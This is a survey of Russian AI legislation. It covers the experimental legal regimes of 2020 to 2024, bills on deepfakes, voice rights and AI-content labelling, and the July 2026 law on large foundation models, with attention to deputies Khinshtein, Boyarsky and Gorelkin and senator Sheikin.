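# Russian legislators and AI law: Khinshtein, Boyarsky, Gorelkin and Sheikin

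## The four legislators and the experimental regimes, 2020 to 2024

Russia's parliament, the Federal Assembly, has an elected lower house, the State Duma, and an upper house, the Federation Council, whose members are called senators. Russia had no general law on artificial intelligence until July 2026, when the Duma adopted a framework act intended mainly as an incentive to developers, according to Denuo's *State Duma adopts draft law on regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Between 2020 and 2024, Russian law dealt with AI mainly through experimental legal regimes, which are time-limited permissions to test a technology under rules that depart from ordinary law. Lawyers in other countries usually call them regulatory sandboxes.

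Four members of parliament have been prominent in this field. Alexander Khinshtein and then Sergey Boyarsky chaired the Duma committee on information policy, information technology and communications, which handled AI bills until September 2026. Anton Gorelkin, a deputy of the ruling United Russia party, is the committee's first deputy chair. The Duma reappointed him in October 2026, as reported in Ведомости's *Горелкин переназначен первым зампредом комитета Госдумы по информполитике* (2026). Senator Artem Sheikin is first deputy chair of the Federation Council's committee on constitutional legislation and deputy head of its council on the digital economy, an advisory body with ten sections, one of which works on AI regulation. Кондратьева (2026), in *Сенатор Шейкин рассказал, какой вклад СФ внес в закон о регулировании ИИ*, quotes him as saying that after five years of work parliament had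 accepted some of the section's proposals and put off others, or left them to government acts.

Under the Constitution, the president, the government, the Federation Council, regional legislatures and any individual deputy or senator may introduce a bill, so Sheikin can do so although he has no vote in the Duma. The Duma assigns the bill to a lead committee, which gathers comments and amendments and recommends passing or rejecting it. Deputies vote three times: on the general idea, on the amendments, and on the finished text. The Federation Council then approves or rejects the bill, and the president signs it. Afterward, the government and its ministries issue subordinate acts, the decrees and orders that fill in whatever the law leaves open. The stages can follow one another quickly. The general law on digital experiments, Российская Федерация's *Об экспериментальных правовых режимах в сфере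 цифровых инноваций в Российской Федерации* (2020), passed the Duma on 22 July 2020 and the Federation Council two days later, and is dated 31 July. A published federal law shows these dates but not the sponsor's name, which readers can find in the Duma's bill database or the press.

### The Moscow experiment

The first AI experiment covered only Moscow, and none of the four legislators wrote the bill for it. Alexander Zhukov, first deputy speaker of the Duma, and Irina Belykh, a member of the committee on legislation and state development, wrote the bill, which appeared in the Duma's database on 7 February 2020, according to Interfax's *Moscow may serve as AI testing ground* (2020). It became Law No. 123-FZ on 24 April and set the experiment to run from 1 July 2020 to 1 July 2025. In the translation in Clifford Chance's *Moscow Acts as Test-bed for Russian AI Regulation* (2020), the law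 defines AI as a set of technological solutions that can imitate human cognitive functions, including learning and deciding without a preset algorithm, with results at least comparable to those of human intellectual work. This definition is broad because it depends mainly on what a program achieves, not on how it works.

Companies and sole traders could apply to join a register of participants. The law left most of the detail to the Moscow city government. According to Interfax, the city could set the conditions and procedures for developing and using AI in Moscow, and the terms on which participants processed personal data stripped of identifying details. Any acts it issued under these powers would lapse when the experiment ended. Lidings' *Starting from 1 July 2020 an experiment will be conducted in Moscow* describes the purpose as learning how the technologies behave and which parts of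 the economy need them before deciding on changes to legislation. Parliament passed a much wider law within three months of the Moscow one, without waiting for the results. Gowling WLG's *A new experimental legal framework in Russia shows the perils and promise* (2020) attributes the speed at least partly to issues that the Moscow law had raised.

### How an experimental regime works

The wider law, No. 258-FZ, took effect on 28 January 2021. It applies nationwide and names eight fields, including medicine, transport, agriculture, finance and public services. The government may add others. By then, officials had picked eight projects for the first regimes, including drone cargo, self-driving cars, automated hotels and contactless medical examinations, according to *Russia introduces regulatory sandboxes for digital innovation*. The description of the procedure below uses the July 2021 wording,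 which predates the 2024 amendments.

A company, a sole trader or, for public services, a public authority can propose a regime. Foreign companies cannot apply, nor can Russian companies in which offshore firms hold at least half the capital. The applicant must not be in insolvency proceedings or have large tax debts, and its directors must not have criminal records. The applicant must also show that existing rules block or seriously hamper the innovation, and that the technology is workable or needs preparation that a trial would allow. The proposal must include a reasoned estimate of the risks and measures to reduce them.

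The application and a draft programme go to an authorised body, in practice the Ministry of Economic Development. The programme lists the provisions that will not apply to the participants and the special rules that replace them, along with the territory, the term, the participants, the safety measures and the indicators for judging the outcome. The ministry has 15 working days to check the application's form. It then asks for opinions from the federal body that regulates the field, a designated business association and, where the regime concerns a particular region, that region's government. They have 25 working days to respond, and the ministry has another 15 to reach its own conclusion. If the ministry, the regulator and the region all object, the proposal fails. If they all support it, or disagree with one another, it goes to the federal government, where a coordinating body has 30 working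 days to try to settle any dispute. If it cannot, the proposal is refused. The statutory periods total 85 working days, or about four months, not counting revisions. The government then approves the programme by decree, except in finance, where the central bank decides.

Parliament plays a small part in this sequence. The ministry sends each proposal to the Federation Council for information, and neither chamber votes on a regime. Deputies do have some influence, because a programme can exclude or change a provision of a federal law only where a federal law expressly allows it. Government and ministerial rules can be set aside without such permission. The Duma therefore had to pass a companion act, No. 331-FZ of 2 July 2021, before most experiments could begin. The act lets a programme adjust the definitions in the road safety law, for example. *What is “Regulatory Path” for Russia?* (Neznamov,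 Chache and Churilova, 2025), a paper by three lawyers at Sberbank, Russia's largest bank, explains that the act also lets participants process anonymised personal data without consent. No regime may restrict constitutional rights, grant tax breaks or affect state secrets or the security of critical information infrastructure.

A regime lasts up to three years. The government can extend it by one year, or by up to a year while it changes the ordinary rules to match. It can also end a regime early if nobody has taken part for six months, if unforeseen dangers appear that the participants cannot remove, or if someone's rights have been harmed. A participant loses its place after more than two breaches of the programme in a calendar year, or more than one gross breach. People who deal with a participant must first be told how the special rules differ from the normal ones, and if they then go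 ahead, the law treats this as consent. Bystanders, such as a pedestrian crossing the path of a driverless car, have a right to notices on goods and at the entrances to a test area, but they do not give consent.

### Driverless transport, from application to accident

For example, Sber Automotive Technologies and a group of co-applicants proposed a regime for carrying passengers, luggage and freight in driverless vehicles in several regions. The economy ministry (Минэкономразвития России) circulated the proposal for opinions with a draft government decree attached. On 29 December 2022 the government issued Resolution No. 2495, which very probably resulted from this proposal, since their titles are nearly the same.

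Two other driverless regimes had begun earlier that year. The economy ministry drafted the decree and programme for the first, the March regime, with other executive bodies and in consultation with business and the public, according to АНО «Цифровая экономика»'s *Правительство утвердило программу ЭПР по эксплуатации беспилотного транспорта* (2022). Neznamov and colleagues describe its terms. The participant, a Yandex company, could run cars with a test driver in a front seat at set places in Moscow, the technology town of Innopolis and the Sirius federal territory. Cars with nobody inside could run only in Innopolis and the Skolkovo innovation centre, under the remote control of a human operator. The October regime concerned trucks on the motorways between Moscow and Saint Petersburg, on the M-12 and on Moscow's outer ring. It covered six companies, including the truck maker KAMAZ and the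 retailer Magnit, for three years.

When those three years ran out, the government extended the truck regime to 2028, added three regions and allowed the trucks to run with no one in the cab from 2026, according to Business Magazine's *Pilot Project for Using Unmanned Trucks on Public Roads Extended Until 2028* (2025). The 2021 text allowed only one extra year. The longer extension fits a 2024 amendment that lets the government extend a regime by up to three years while changing its conditions.

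That amendment is part of Law No. 169-FZ of 8 July 2024, which mainly concerns harm. President Putin prompted the law. After an AI conference in November 2021, he told the government to determine who is responsible for damage done by AI in these experiments and to find a common approach to liability insurance. After the same conference in November 2023, he asked the government to amend the legislation together with the Duma, as Neznamov and colleagues recount. Digital Policy Alert's *Passed Bill establishing Digital Innovation and AI in Experimental Legal Regimes* dates the bill, No. 512628-8, to 15 December 2023 and its passage through the Duma to 19 June 2024. The bill also removed the ban on applicants with criminal records.

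Suppose a driverless truck injures a motorist on the M-11. The victim can claim compensation under the Civil Code from whoever caused the harm, even if the operator broke no rule. This was already true in 2020, but the original law only allowed a programme to require liability insurance. Since 5 January 2025, every programme has had to provide for it. The regulator for the field, which for a truck would be the transport ministry, must then set up a commission to examine the nature and extent of the injury, the circumstances that may have caused it and ways to prevent another. The commission's conclusion can be grounds for suspending the operator's right to take part, according to Garant's *Procedure for the work of the commission for reviewing cases of harm* (2025). A suspension lasts until the operator corrects the breaches, and the operator may challenge it in court.

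Баттахов and Овчинникова (2024) argue in *Страхование гражданской ответственности за причинение вреда при внедрении искусственного интеллекта* that the law does not identify clearly enough which of the many specialists involved at different stages of building an AI system is liable. This matters for insurance because, under the Civil Code, a liability policy can cover only a person who may bear the liability. An operator that insures the developer of its software could therefore find that it has bought cover for the wrong party. The two jurists also want the law itself to fix the insured event, the sum and the method of payment, which each programme now sets separately. They would also extend the law to environmental harm, which it leaves out.

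Defenders of the amendments have a partial answer. Neznamov and colleagues present the commission as the way to find out who was responsible, and the law firm Zuykov says the law's aims include widening the range of liable persons and recording which AI technologies are in use and who is responsible for them. A record would help an injured person know whom to sue. The commission does less for the insurance problem, because it meets after the accident and the parties to an insurance contract need to know beforehand who is liable.

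### What the experiments have produced

Neznamov and colleagues counted 16 regimes in 2025, most of them in transport and health, and more have followed. Their detailed rules are set by government decrees, which deputies don't vote on. One of the later regimes covers delivery robots in 34 regions for three years, according to Агентство «Москва»'s *Экспериментальный правовой режим для роботов-доставщиков введен в 34 регионах РФ*. A robot may be no wider than 80 centimetres, weigh no more than 120 kilograms unloaded and travel no faster than 25 kilometres an hour, and it must carry a QR code that identifies its operator. The fleet could reach 12,000 by the end of the third year. The driverless tram regime grew from two regions to four in October 2026. In the Sverdlovsk region, trams with a test driver in the cab must cover at least 3,000 kilometres in the first half of the year and 6,000 in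 the second, according to Российская газета's *Правительство расширило эксперимент по беспилотным трамваям* (2026).

Under the law, participants report before a regime expires. After public discussion, the economy ministry then draws up a joint assessment of whether the special rules should become general ones, with or without changes. Since the 2024 amendments, the government must also give both chambers an annual report on the regimes, according to *Предусмотрено страхование рисков при реализации экспериментального правового режима*, a prosecutors' summary of the law. This gives deputies and senators a regular occasion to question ministers about the regimes, which the 2020 law did not.

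There is less data on results. Driverless trucks have covered more than 20 million kilometres since 2023, according to Агентство «Москва»'s *Минтранс РФ выберет регион для эксперимента по беспилотной логистике* (2026). This is evidence that the regimes permit real use at scale, but without an accident rate it is little evidence of safety. Neznamov and colleagues cite surveys in which the share of AI developers who saw regulation as a major obstacle fell from 35% in 2021 to 22% in 2023. The regimes may have contributed to this fall, but the surveys cover AI regulation as a whole and cannot isolate the regimes' effect.

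A better test is whether the experiments have led to permanent law, since improving the general rules is one of their declared aims. For driverless vehicles, they mostly have not. A bill on highly automated vehicles was still in preparation in 2025, three years after the first road regimes began. In October 2026 Ivan Evstifeev, deputy chair of the Federation Council's economic policy committee, was still calling for a timely move from experiments to full regulation, in Парламентская газета's *Сенатор Евстифеев призвал перейти к полноценному регулированию беспилотных систем* (2026). Ефремов (2024), in *Перспективы развития экспериментального правового регулирования в сфере цифровых и технологических инноваций*, finds that the rules on experiments have themselves grown more fragmented. Neznamov and colleagues, who work at a bank with a large stake in AI, are less critical of the patchwork.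 They argue that a mixture of statutes, technical standards and ethical codes, worked out sector by sector, leaves room for innovation that a single comprehensive act like the European Union's would not.

### The law on recommendation algorithms

The information policy committee's first rules for automated systems covered the programs that choose which posts, films or goods a person sees online. Law No. 408-FZ of 31 July 2023 set these rules by amending the federal law on information. Digital Policy Alert's *Federal Law No. 408-FZ establishing rules for digital platforms' recommendation algorithms* lists its introduction on 23 June and its adoption on 28 July. It took effect on 1 October. The law falls within the fields of both Khinshtein and Gorelkin, but these dates do not show how much of the text either man wrote.

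The law applies to the owners of websites and programs that collect and analyse data on users' preferences to select what to show them. Owners must tell users that they use recommendation technology, publish a document explaining it in terms users can understand, and give a name and an email address for legal correspondence. They may not use the technology in ways that violate people's rights or spread information that breaks federal law. *Алгоритмы на службе у государства и корпораций*, in the newsletter pzapiska, lists Yandex, the social network VK and the online shops Ozon and Wildberries among the services affected. It adds that Roskomnadzor, the state communications regulator, gained the power to block a service whose algorithms distribute illegal information.

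The experimental regimes loosen rules for a few volunteers, but this law put duties on every service of the kind. The duties were light. A company has to describe the general principles of its system, which is much less than opening the code or letting an outsider test what the system does, and pzapiska considers the amendments largely a framework. A service could be blocked, which is a drastic penalty for a missing notice when millions of people use it, but for more than two years the law had no fines of its own for lesser failures. A bill to create them reached the Duma on 14 November 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Bill amending Code of Administrative Offenses*. The president signed it on 26 June 2026, and Denuo's *New fines for breaching rules on authentication and application of recommendation technology* (2026) calls the new penalties fairly substantial. By then the committee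 had spent much of its time on AI-made content, beginning with the first deepfake bills.

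## Bills on deepfakes and labelling, 2023 to June 2026

The idea of a compulsory label for AI-made content came from outside parliament. In May 2023 the rector of a technical university in Moscow wrote to Maksut Shadaev, the minister of digital development, proposing that a government decree make a special graphic sign mandatory. The Duma began work on the concept of a bill that June, when Khinshtein chaired the information policy committee. It argued that labels would reduce the risk from fake news, according to Realnoe Vremya's *Labelling AI-generated content*. One option, described in Realnoe Vremya's *‘Made using AI’*, was to follow Western countries and make the large technology companies do the labelling. Experts mostly liked the idea but warned against slowing the technology down.

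In October 2023 Российская газета reported that work had begun on a document that would define "voice synthesis" and set out liability. In February 2024 Prime Minister Mikhail Mishustin gave the Ministry of Digital Development until 19 March to develop ways of identifying unreliable information, including content from neural networks, according to www1.ru's *Tightening the Screws on Artificial Intelligence* (2024). None of this had led to a law by September 2024, when members of parliament introduced two bills, one to amend the Civil Code and one to amend the Criminal Code.

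### A right over one's voice

Professional announcers had asked the Duma for protection in January 2023, because they expected synthetic speech to become cheaper than hiring them. The best-known case was Alyona Andronova's. She was a dubbing actress who had recorded texts for Tinkoff Bank, and she said the bank's staff had assured her that it would use a synthetic version of her voice only in its call centre and digital assistant. The voice later appeared in pornographic videos. In August 2024 a Moscow district court rejected her claim against the bank. Her contract gave the bank exclusive rights in the recordings with no time limit and allowed it to pass them to others, and the bank showed that it had not synthesised the voice itself. Хохлова (2025), a judge of the Second Court of Cassation, describes the case in *Уголовно-правовые и цивилистические аспекты охраны голоса* and names it as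 one of the reasons for the voice bill.

Sheikin, three other senators (Klishas, Kuvshinova and Smashnev) and the Duma deputy Bessarabov sponsored that bill, No. 718834-8. It would add an Article 152.3 to the Civil Code, modelled on the existing Article 152.1, which protects a person's image. Publishing or using a recording of a person's voice, real or recreated, would require that person's consent. The article also covers the use of a voice after death and lists cases in which no consent is necessary. A person whose right was infringed could demand that the recordings be destroyed, removed from the internet and no longer used. In their explanatory note, the sponsors argued that the Code did not require consent when a neural network had processed a voice, and that unscrupulous parties to contracts exploited this gap.

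The government issued a negative opinion on the bill, signed by Dmitry Grigorenko, the head of its staff. He argued that the law already protects voices. He said Article 150 of the Civil Code covers a person's intangible goods, which include the voice, and the Code's general remedies allow a court to stop an infringement and restore the situation that existed before it. He added that the law on personal data provides compensation for moral harm, and that performers have rights in sound recordings. The Codification Council, the presidential council that reviews changes to civil legislation, also declined to support the bill. It called the new article redundant because the list of intangible goods is open-ended, as the Constitutional Court has repeatedly held.

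Grigorenko's point about personal data is weaker than it looks because, as Khokhlova explains, a voice counts as biometric personal data only when an organisation uses it to establish who someone is. A bank that checks a caller's identity by voice does this, but a company that uses a synthetic copy of an actress's voice to read out an advertisement does not. The general protection of Article 150 does apply to the actress, but moral harm is hard to prove, compensation is slow to obtain, and there are no clear criteria for its amount.

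Хохлова nevertheless agrees with the government that a separate article is unnecessary. She would add the voice to Article 152.1 and require consent for any recreated image or voice. She also considers it a serious fault that the draft allows any use of a voice if the person was paid for the recording. Read literally, the draft would not have helped Andronova, assuming the bank paid her, and would not protect most of the announcers who had asked for help, since they record for a living. Until the law changes, Хохлова advises them to state in each contract whether the client may synthesise their voice, for what purpose, and what the penalty is for a breach. The bill was still pending when her article appeared in February 2025.

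### Heavier penalties for faked identities

Deputy Yaroslav Nilov and Senator Alexey Pushkov introduced the criminal bill, No. 718538-8, on 16 September 2024. It would raise the penalties for six offences when the offender uses the image or voice of the victim or another person, "including falsified or artificially created" ones, or their biometric data. The offences are defamation, theft, fraud, computer fraud, extortion, and causing property damage by deception or abuse of trust. In their explanatory note, the sponsors wrote that a non-specialist can hardly tell modern fakes from reality. They listed image and voice separately from biometric data because these may or may not legally count as biometric data, depending on how someone uses them.

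Suppose a fraudster clones a woman's voice from her voice messages, phones her father pretending to be her, and persuades him to pay 300,000 roubles after a supposed car accident. Under the proposed Article 152.3, the daughter could sue the caller for using her voice without consent, without having to prove fraud. But she would have to find him and bring the case herself, and winning would not return her father's money. The criminal bill would give her no claim. The police would pursue the caller for defrauding her father, which is already a crime, and if they caught him, he would face a heavier sentence for using a cloned voice. If a publisher cloned her voice for an audiobook, only the civil right would help, because there would be no fraud to punish. The civil right is therefore most useful against companies that can be identified and located.

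Jurists disagree about whether using a deepfake makes fraud more serious. L. V. Golovko argues that fraud is the same crime however the offender deceives the victim, and that existing criminal law is sufficient. N. F. Bodrov and A. K. Lebedeva think these crimes are more dangerous, because a deepfake is made to mislead and exposing it takes special programs or experts. Алихаджиева (2025) reviews both positions in *Перспективы установления уголовной ответственности за совершение преступлений с использованием технологий подмены личности* and supports heavier punishment, but criticises the bill in detail.

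Her main complaint is that the list leaves out pornography, incitement to suicide, interference in elections, false reports of terrorism and the falsification of evidence, although a deepfake could be used in any of them. The wording also varies between offences, mentioning the victim's relatives for extortion but not for fraud, although fraudsters often imitate relatives. (The phrase "another person" would probably cover them anyway.) Using someone's real voice recording could also overlap with the offence of illegally handling personal data, which parliament added to the Criminal Code in November 2024.

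Alikhadzhieva would instead add one general aggravating circumstance to Article 63 of the Code. The bill would create a "qualifying feature", which moves a particular offence into a higher range of penalties. An aggravating circumstance under Article 63 applies to crimes in general and leads the judge to a stricter sentence within the ordinary range. Her version would not need amending whenever criminals found a new use for deepfakes, but it would not raise the maximum sentence for any offence. The bill was still before the Duma when she published her article in April 2025.

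### AI likenesses in election campaigns

Lawmakers made more progress on elections. In September 2024 a senior member of parliament suggested that a complete ban on AI in campaigning might be necessary, according to *Russian MPs to tackle deepfakes* (2024). The law the Duma passed on 21 April 2026 is narrower. A campaign may use an AI-made image or voice of a person only if that person is an adult Russian citizen who has given written consent beforehand. Parties may use AI-made images and voices of their own candidates, and candidates may use digital versions of themselves, including in material for a general audience, as Business Magazine's *Russian Parliament Restricts Use of AI Avatars in Election Campaigns* (2026) reports.

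The president signed the law on 2 May. www1.ru describes its scope a little differently, as a ban on AI-made images and voices of real, fictional and dead people without their written consent, with an exception only for candidates who use their own likeness. The two accounts mostly agree in practice, because dead and fictional people cannot give written consent. A party could not use AI to show a deceased leader addressing voters or to fill an advertisement with invented supporters. The accounts differ on whether the exception covers a party as well as the candidate in person.

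The rules were ready for the Duma election of September 2026, the first with AI in wide use. Ella Pamfilova, the head of the Central Election Commission, had called neural networks in campaigning a "growing challenge" because deepfakes were becoming harder to tell from authentic recordings. A consent rule works much better on parties and candidates, who campaign under their own names and have something to lose, than on an anonymous channel that publishes a fake confession two days before the vote. Senator Vladimir Dzhabarov, who heads a Federation Council commission on state sovereignty, was worried about such actors and warned that people planning to interfere in the elections were recruiting AI specialists.

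### The dispute over mandatory labelling

In 2025 several deputies still wanted all AI-generated content to be labelled. Andrey Svintsov proposed in April that Russia begin regulating AI with mandatory labelling, according to www1.ru's *Technology Development or Security?* (2025). In July Boyarsky, who had by then succeeded Khinshtein as committee chair, called for mandatory labels on AI-made texts, images and videos. He argued that many news outlets were already using AI to write or process their material, and that readers have the right to know whether a person or a machine wrote a text. www1.ru's *Created by Non-Humans* (2025) presents this as a matter of honesty toward readers, which is a different aim from catching fraudsters.

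Three other deputies, Dmitry Gusev, Alexey Zhuravlyov and Mikhail Delyagin, sponsored the bill. It was almost certainly No. 1069302-8, which reached the Duma on 14 November 2025 and, according to Digital Policy Alert, failed there on 10 June 2026. A companion bill, No. 1069331-8, would have set the penalties. The official titles mention only video, but according to Sostav's *Госдума отклонила законопроект об обязательной маркировке ИИ-контента* (2026), the sponsors wanted the mark "Made by AI" on any generated product, including images and texts.

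In April 2026 the information policy committee recommended that the Duma reject the bill as excessive and hard to implement. Gorelkin said that the labelling duty would cover "90% of the entire internet" and that fraudsters would ignore it, according to Business Magazine's *Russian Duma Committee Rejects Bill Mandating AI-Generated Content Labeling Online* (2026). When Gusev presented the bill to the Duma in June, he said that 70% of citizens cannot tell an AI-made video from a real one and that such videos mislead Russians every day, according to Sostav. Anyone who posted one without a label would be liable, and Gusev said that checking this would be easy and cost nothing extra. Gorelkin objected that the sponsors had not settled at what stage someone must apply the label or who would be responsible for its accuracy. The deputies voted the bill down.

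Gorelkin's figure needs some care. In a March interview, he said that neural networks made more than half of the content on social platforms and that the share might grow to 90%, according to www1.ru (2026). A month later, he presented that forecast as a figure for the whole internet. The objection also depends on what the label would cover. If the duty applied to every text polished with a chatbot, labels would soon be so common that readers would stop noticing them. If it applied only to video, as the bill's title suggests, the burden would be much smaller.

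It would be smaller still if the duty covered only realistic fakes of people and events. The European Union chose a similar approach. On the day the Duma rejected the bill, the European Commission's *Commission publishes Code of Practice on marking and labelling AI-generated content* (2026) announced practical guidance for duties that were to apply from 2 August. These duties require clear labels in key cases, such as deepfakes and AI-made text on matters of public interest. A narrow duty would answer most of Gorelkin's argument about volume, but not his question about who applies the label.

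His point about fraudsters is stronger. Someone who clones a voice to steal money already risks prison, so a fine for a missing label will not deter him, and a phone call has nowhere to display a label. Labels could help him a little if people came to assume that anything unlabelled was real. But fraudsters break most rules, and this alone is a poor reason to have no rules for everyone else. Honest users would comply and accurately inform their audiences, which was all Boyarsky had asked for. Many other users are careless, such as channels that repost a striking video without asking where it came from. A labelling duty with a modest fine might change their behaviour, because the authorities would not have to prove an intention to deceive.

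They would still have to prove that AI had made the video, and Gusev was too optimistic about this. A label is easy to check, but if it is missing, somebody has to examine the file. If most citizens cannot recognise a fake, as Gusev himself said, experts would have to be paid to do it. The public still seems to want a law. In a poll by the recruitment service SuperJob, 56% of Russians supported mandatory labelling, although every expert interviewed for Realnoe Vremya's *AI content labelling* considered it impossible to label all AI-made content.

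Gorelkin's alternative was to label what people make without AI, like farm products on a shop shelf. This would require fewer labels if human work does become the minority. A cheat could get around Gusev's bill by leaving a label off, but under Gorelkin's scheme he would have to make a false claim, which is easier to condemn once someone exposes it. Exposing it would be harder, though, because an author would need some way to show that they had not used AI.

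The committee's recommendation went against what Boyarsky, its chair, had called for nine months earlier. He may have changed his mind or preferred to leave the matter to the government, whose draft AI law of March 2026 contained its own labelling duty for audiovisual material. On 5 June 2026, five days before the vote, Sheikin told the St Petersburg economic forum that society needed a "digital immunity" to fakes, built on critical thinking, and predicted that people would increasingly value verified data, as Кадиева (2026) reports in *Сенатор Шейкин*. This remedy is softer than the enforceable right he had proposed in 2024, but the two are compatible, and he did not withdraw the earlier proposal in the speech.

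Gorelkin's objections applied to the ministry's draft as much as to Gusev's bill. The version the Duma passed in July requires large platforms to offer users a way to label AI-made content, but nobody has to use it, according to Meduza (2026). Парламентская газета's *Контент, созданный фундаментальными моделями ИИ, предложили маркировать* (2026) reports that by mid-August four deputies had introduced a new bill to make labels compulsory.

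## From competing drafts to the AI law of July 2026

For years, many people in Russia thought that AI was changing too quickly for a general law and that early rules would only hold it back. An industry alliance adopted a code of ethics in 2021, and the central bank sent financial firms a separate code in July 2025. Пащенко (2026), in *Законопроект об искусственном интеллекте*, dates a more systematic approach to the middle of 2025, when the government set up a centre for AI development. The president added a commission on AI in February 2026.

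In April 2025 Duma deputies were already discussing a draft law, "On Regulation of Artificial Intelligence Systems in Russia", which would have banned systems with an "unacceptable level of risk" and made developers liable for harm done by neural networks, as www1.ru reported. That September a Duma working group preparing an AI bill proposed a definition covering any system that processes data in a way reminiscent of intelligent behaviour, using machine learning or statistical methods, to produce content, forecasts, recommendations or decisions, according to www1.ru (2025). Marina Dubrovskaya, a lawyer commenting on the project, expected the bill to focus on the security of personal data and not to be prohibitive. Either the deputies had moved away from bans since the spring or more than one text was in circulation.

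The Duma eventually passed a government bill instead, without the working group's definition. The 2026 AI law uses almost the same definition as the 2020 law on the Moscow experiment, which requires results comparable to those of human intellectual work. The difference matters for borderline cases such as a simple statistical program that scores loan applicants, which would clearly have been AI under the deputies' definition but may not be under the law.

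### The ministry's draft of March 2026

The Ministry of Digital Development published its draft on 18 March 2026 and took comments until 15 April. The draft covered the whole AI market apart from uses such as defence, state security and policing, and set separate duties for the developer of a model, the operator of a system, the owner of a service and the user. KKMP, a Moscow law firm, told clients that a company would be an operator if it connected its software to someone else's model or added its own prompts and filters. If it opened the result to outside users, it would also be a service owner.

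Suppose a bank built a chatbot on a licensed model and the chatbot produced something illegal. Under the draft, the bank and the model's developer would each be liable in proportion to their fault if they knew, or should have known, that this could happen. They could escape liability by proving that they had taken exhaustive measures to prevent it. If the bank paid compensation, it could recover the money from the developer only by proving that the harm came entirely from a defect that existed at handover and that reasonable care would not have revealed. A customer who deliberately provoked the result would also be liable. KKMP's *Минцифры представило законопроект о регулировании искусственного интеллекта в России* (2026) summarizes these rules.

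The draft also required a business that let AI make decisions without a human to tell its customers, who would gain the right to ask for an explanation and for a person to review the decision. In cases chosen by the government, people could refuse AI and have a human serve them. State information systems and the most important state-owned infrastructure could use only "trusted models", which had to meet the requirements of the FSB, the security service, and FSTEC, the agency for technical and export control.

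### Why the government rewrote it

Some of this would have been expensive. Another law firm, BGP, warned in *Закон об ИИ в России* (2026) that most companies using AI had already cut their spending on human customer service and would have to build a backup channel. Social networks would also need time and money to detect AI-made material automatically. Российская газета, the government's newspaper, reported that the drafters took account of proposals from business and moved the focus from neural networks in general to large foundation models, the general-purpose programs that many other services run on.

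The Codification Council, which had also opposed the bill on voices, found that parts of the draft contradicted the Civil Code and undermined the foundations of copyright, according to Denuo. The draft would have protected any original creation, whether a person or an automated system had made it. Under the Code, an author is a person whose creative work produced the result, so the draft would have protected some works that had no author in the usual sense.

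The changes came in stages. A version from May still had a register of trusted models and offered national and sovereign models access to state data for training, with the approval of the FSB and FSTEC, according to www1.ru (2026). www1.ru's *AI Law "Lost its Teeth"* (2026) reported that by 22 June the drafters had removed compulsory labelling and postponed the rules on copyright and liability. Denuo attributes the cuts to the Council's criticism. This is convincing for liability and the ownership of AI-made works, which are matters of civil law, but less so for compulsory labelling. Removing that requirement suited the platforms and matched what Gorelkin had been arguing since April about the deputies' own labelling bill.

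| Point | Ministry's draft, March 2026 | Law adopted in July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | AI technologies in general | Large foundation models |
| Russian models | One test for sovereign and national models: Russians carry out every stage in Russia, on datasets compiled there | Separate tests; a national model may contain foreign components under an open licence |
| Training on protected works | Any developer may use a lawful copy or a publicly available work | Only for training sovereign and national models, and without bypassing technical barriers |
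| Labelling | AI services must label audio and video; platforms with over 100,000 daily users must check, then label or delete | Users may add a label; platforms with over 500,000 daily users must make this possible |
| Liability | Divided among developer, operator, service owner and user | No detailed division |
| Works made by AI | Protected if original, whoever or whatever made them | No rule on protection; providers must tell users who owns the rights |

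The law allows developers to train AI on copyrighted works without the rights holder's consent if they have a lawful copy or the work is publicly available with no technical barrier such as a paywall. sl.legal's *Russia adopted its first AI law* (2026) and Pepeliaev Group's *The First Dedicated Law Concerning AI* (2026) both describe an exception for training in the law as adopted, and Digital Policy Alert's *Federation Council adopted Bill on Supporting the Development of Artificial Intelligence Technologies* records one in the text the senators approved. www1.ru listed copyright among the postponed subjects, but it was describing a text that the government had not yet introduced. Denuo expects training under the exception to be free of charge, since the law doesn't mention payment. Personal data found in the same material stays under the ordinary data protection rules.

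The exception covers only the training of sovereign and national models, but a model can receive that status only once it exists and has passed a review. A developer must therefore copy the works before it knows whether its model qualifies. If the government refused the status, publishers might argue that the training had been an infringement. The rules on assigning the status could remove this risk, for example by letting developers register a model before training it.

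### Thirteen days in the Duma

The government introduced the bill on 25 June 2026. Deputy Prime Minister Dmitry Grigorenko, who had signed the negative opinion on the voice bill, oversaw the AI bill's preparation. The Duma held the first reading on 7 July and the second and third on 8 July. The Federation Council approved the bill on 17 July, according to Interfax's *Russian Federation Council approves law on developing AI technologies* (2026). Putin signed it as Federal Law No. 243-FZ on 26 July, and the official portal published it the same day.

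This timetable gave legislators about a day to amend the text between readings. The report by Агентство «Москва» shows that the main features were already in the text at the first reading, including the threshold of 1 billion parameters, the two categories of Russian model and optional labelling. Legislators may have changed details, but the law's basic design came from the government.

Sheikin says that parliament accepted some of the Federation Council's proposals. Senators vote only on the finished text, so their ideas must have entered earlier, either through amendments in the Duma or in talks with the ministry. It was probably through talks, given the short time between readings. The senators may have had real influence this way, but it is hard to separate from that of the companies and lawyers who were lobbying for changes in the same months.

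### What counts as a large foundation model

The law has only 13 articles, and its main duties concern large foundation models. It defines these as programs that perform intellectual tasks at a level comparable to or better than a human's, learn from datasets, serve as a basis for other software, handle many different tasks and contain at least 1 billion parameters (the numbers a neural network adjusts during training).

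The numerical threshold is low. Denuo notes that businesses already use models with 3 billion or more parameters. The requirement that a model perform many different tasks excludes far more software. A program that only recommends films or reads X-rays is exempt, however large it is. The law covers ChatGPT, DeepSeek and the Russian models GigaChat and YandexGPT, according to *Artificial Intelligence Draft Law Passed by the State Duma* (Thotahewage and Tarasenko, 2026). Foreign models remain legal.

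Anyone who offers a large foundation model must tell users who owns the rights to what they make with it and give them the option to add a notice that AI was involved. Only developers of sovereign and national models have to take security measures, set operating rules and keep technical documentation. A company that doesn't want the state's benefits therefore has fewer obligations under this law than one that does, even if its model is more powerful. The law provides for liability but sets no penalties of its own, as was initially the case with the 2023 law on recommendation algorithms.

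### Sovereign and national models

To apply for either status, a developer must be a Russian company under Russian control. The state, a region, a municipality or a Russian citizen with no other nationality must hold more than 50% of the votes, directly or through other companies. Thotahewage and Tarasenko put the threshold at "50% or more", but the other legal summaries give it as more than half. Both kinds of model must process requests and store data in centres in Russia owned by Russian companies.

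The Russian developer of a sovereign model must carry out every stage of development and be able to reproduce all of it, including the training and the initial coefficients (the numbers from which training starts). A national model may include foreign components, even a complete foreign model, if they are under an open licence. Its developer must still determine and modify its "essential characteristics", such as its structure, software and adjustable parameters. The government will decide which characteristics count.

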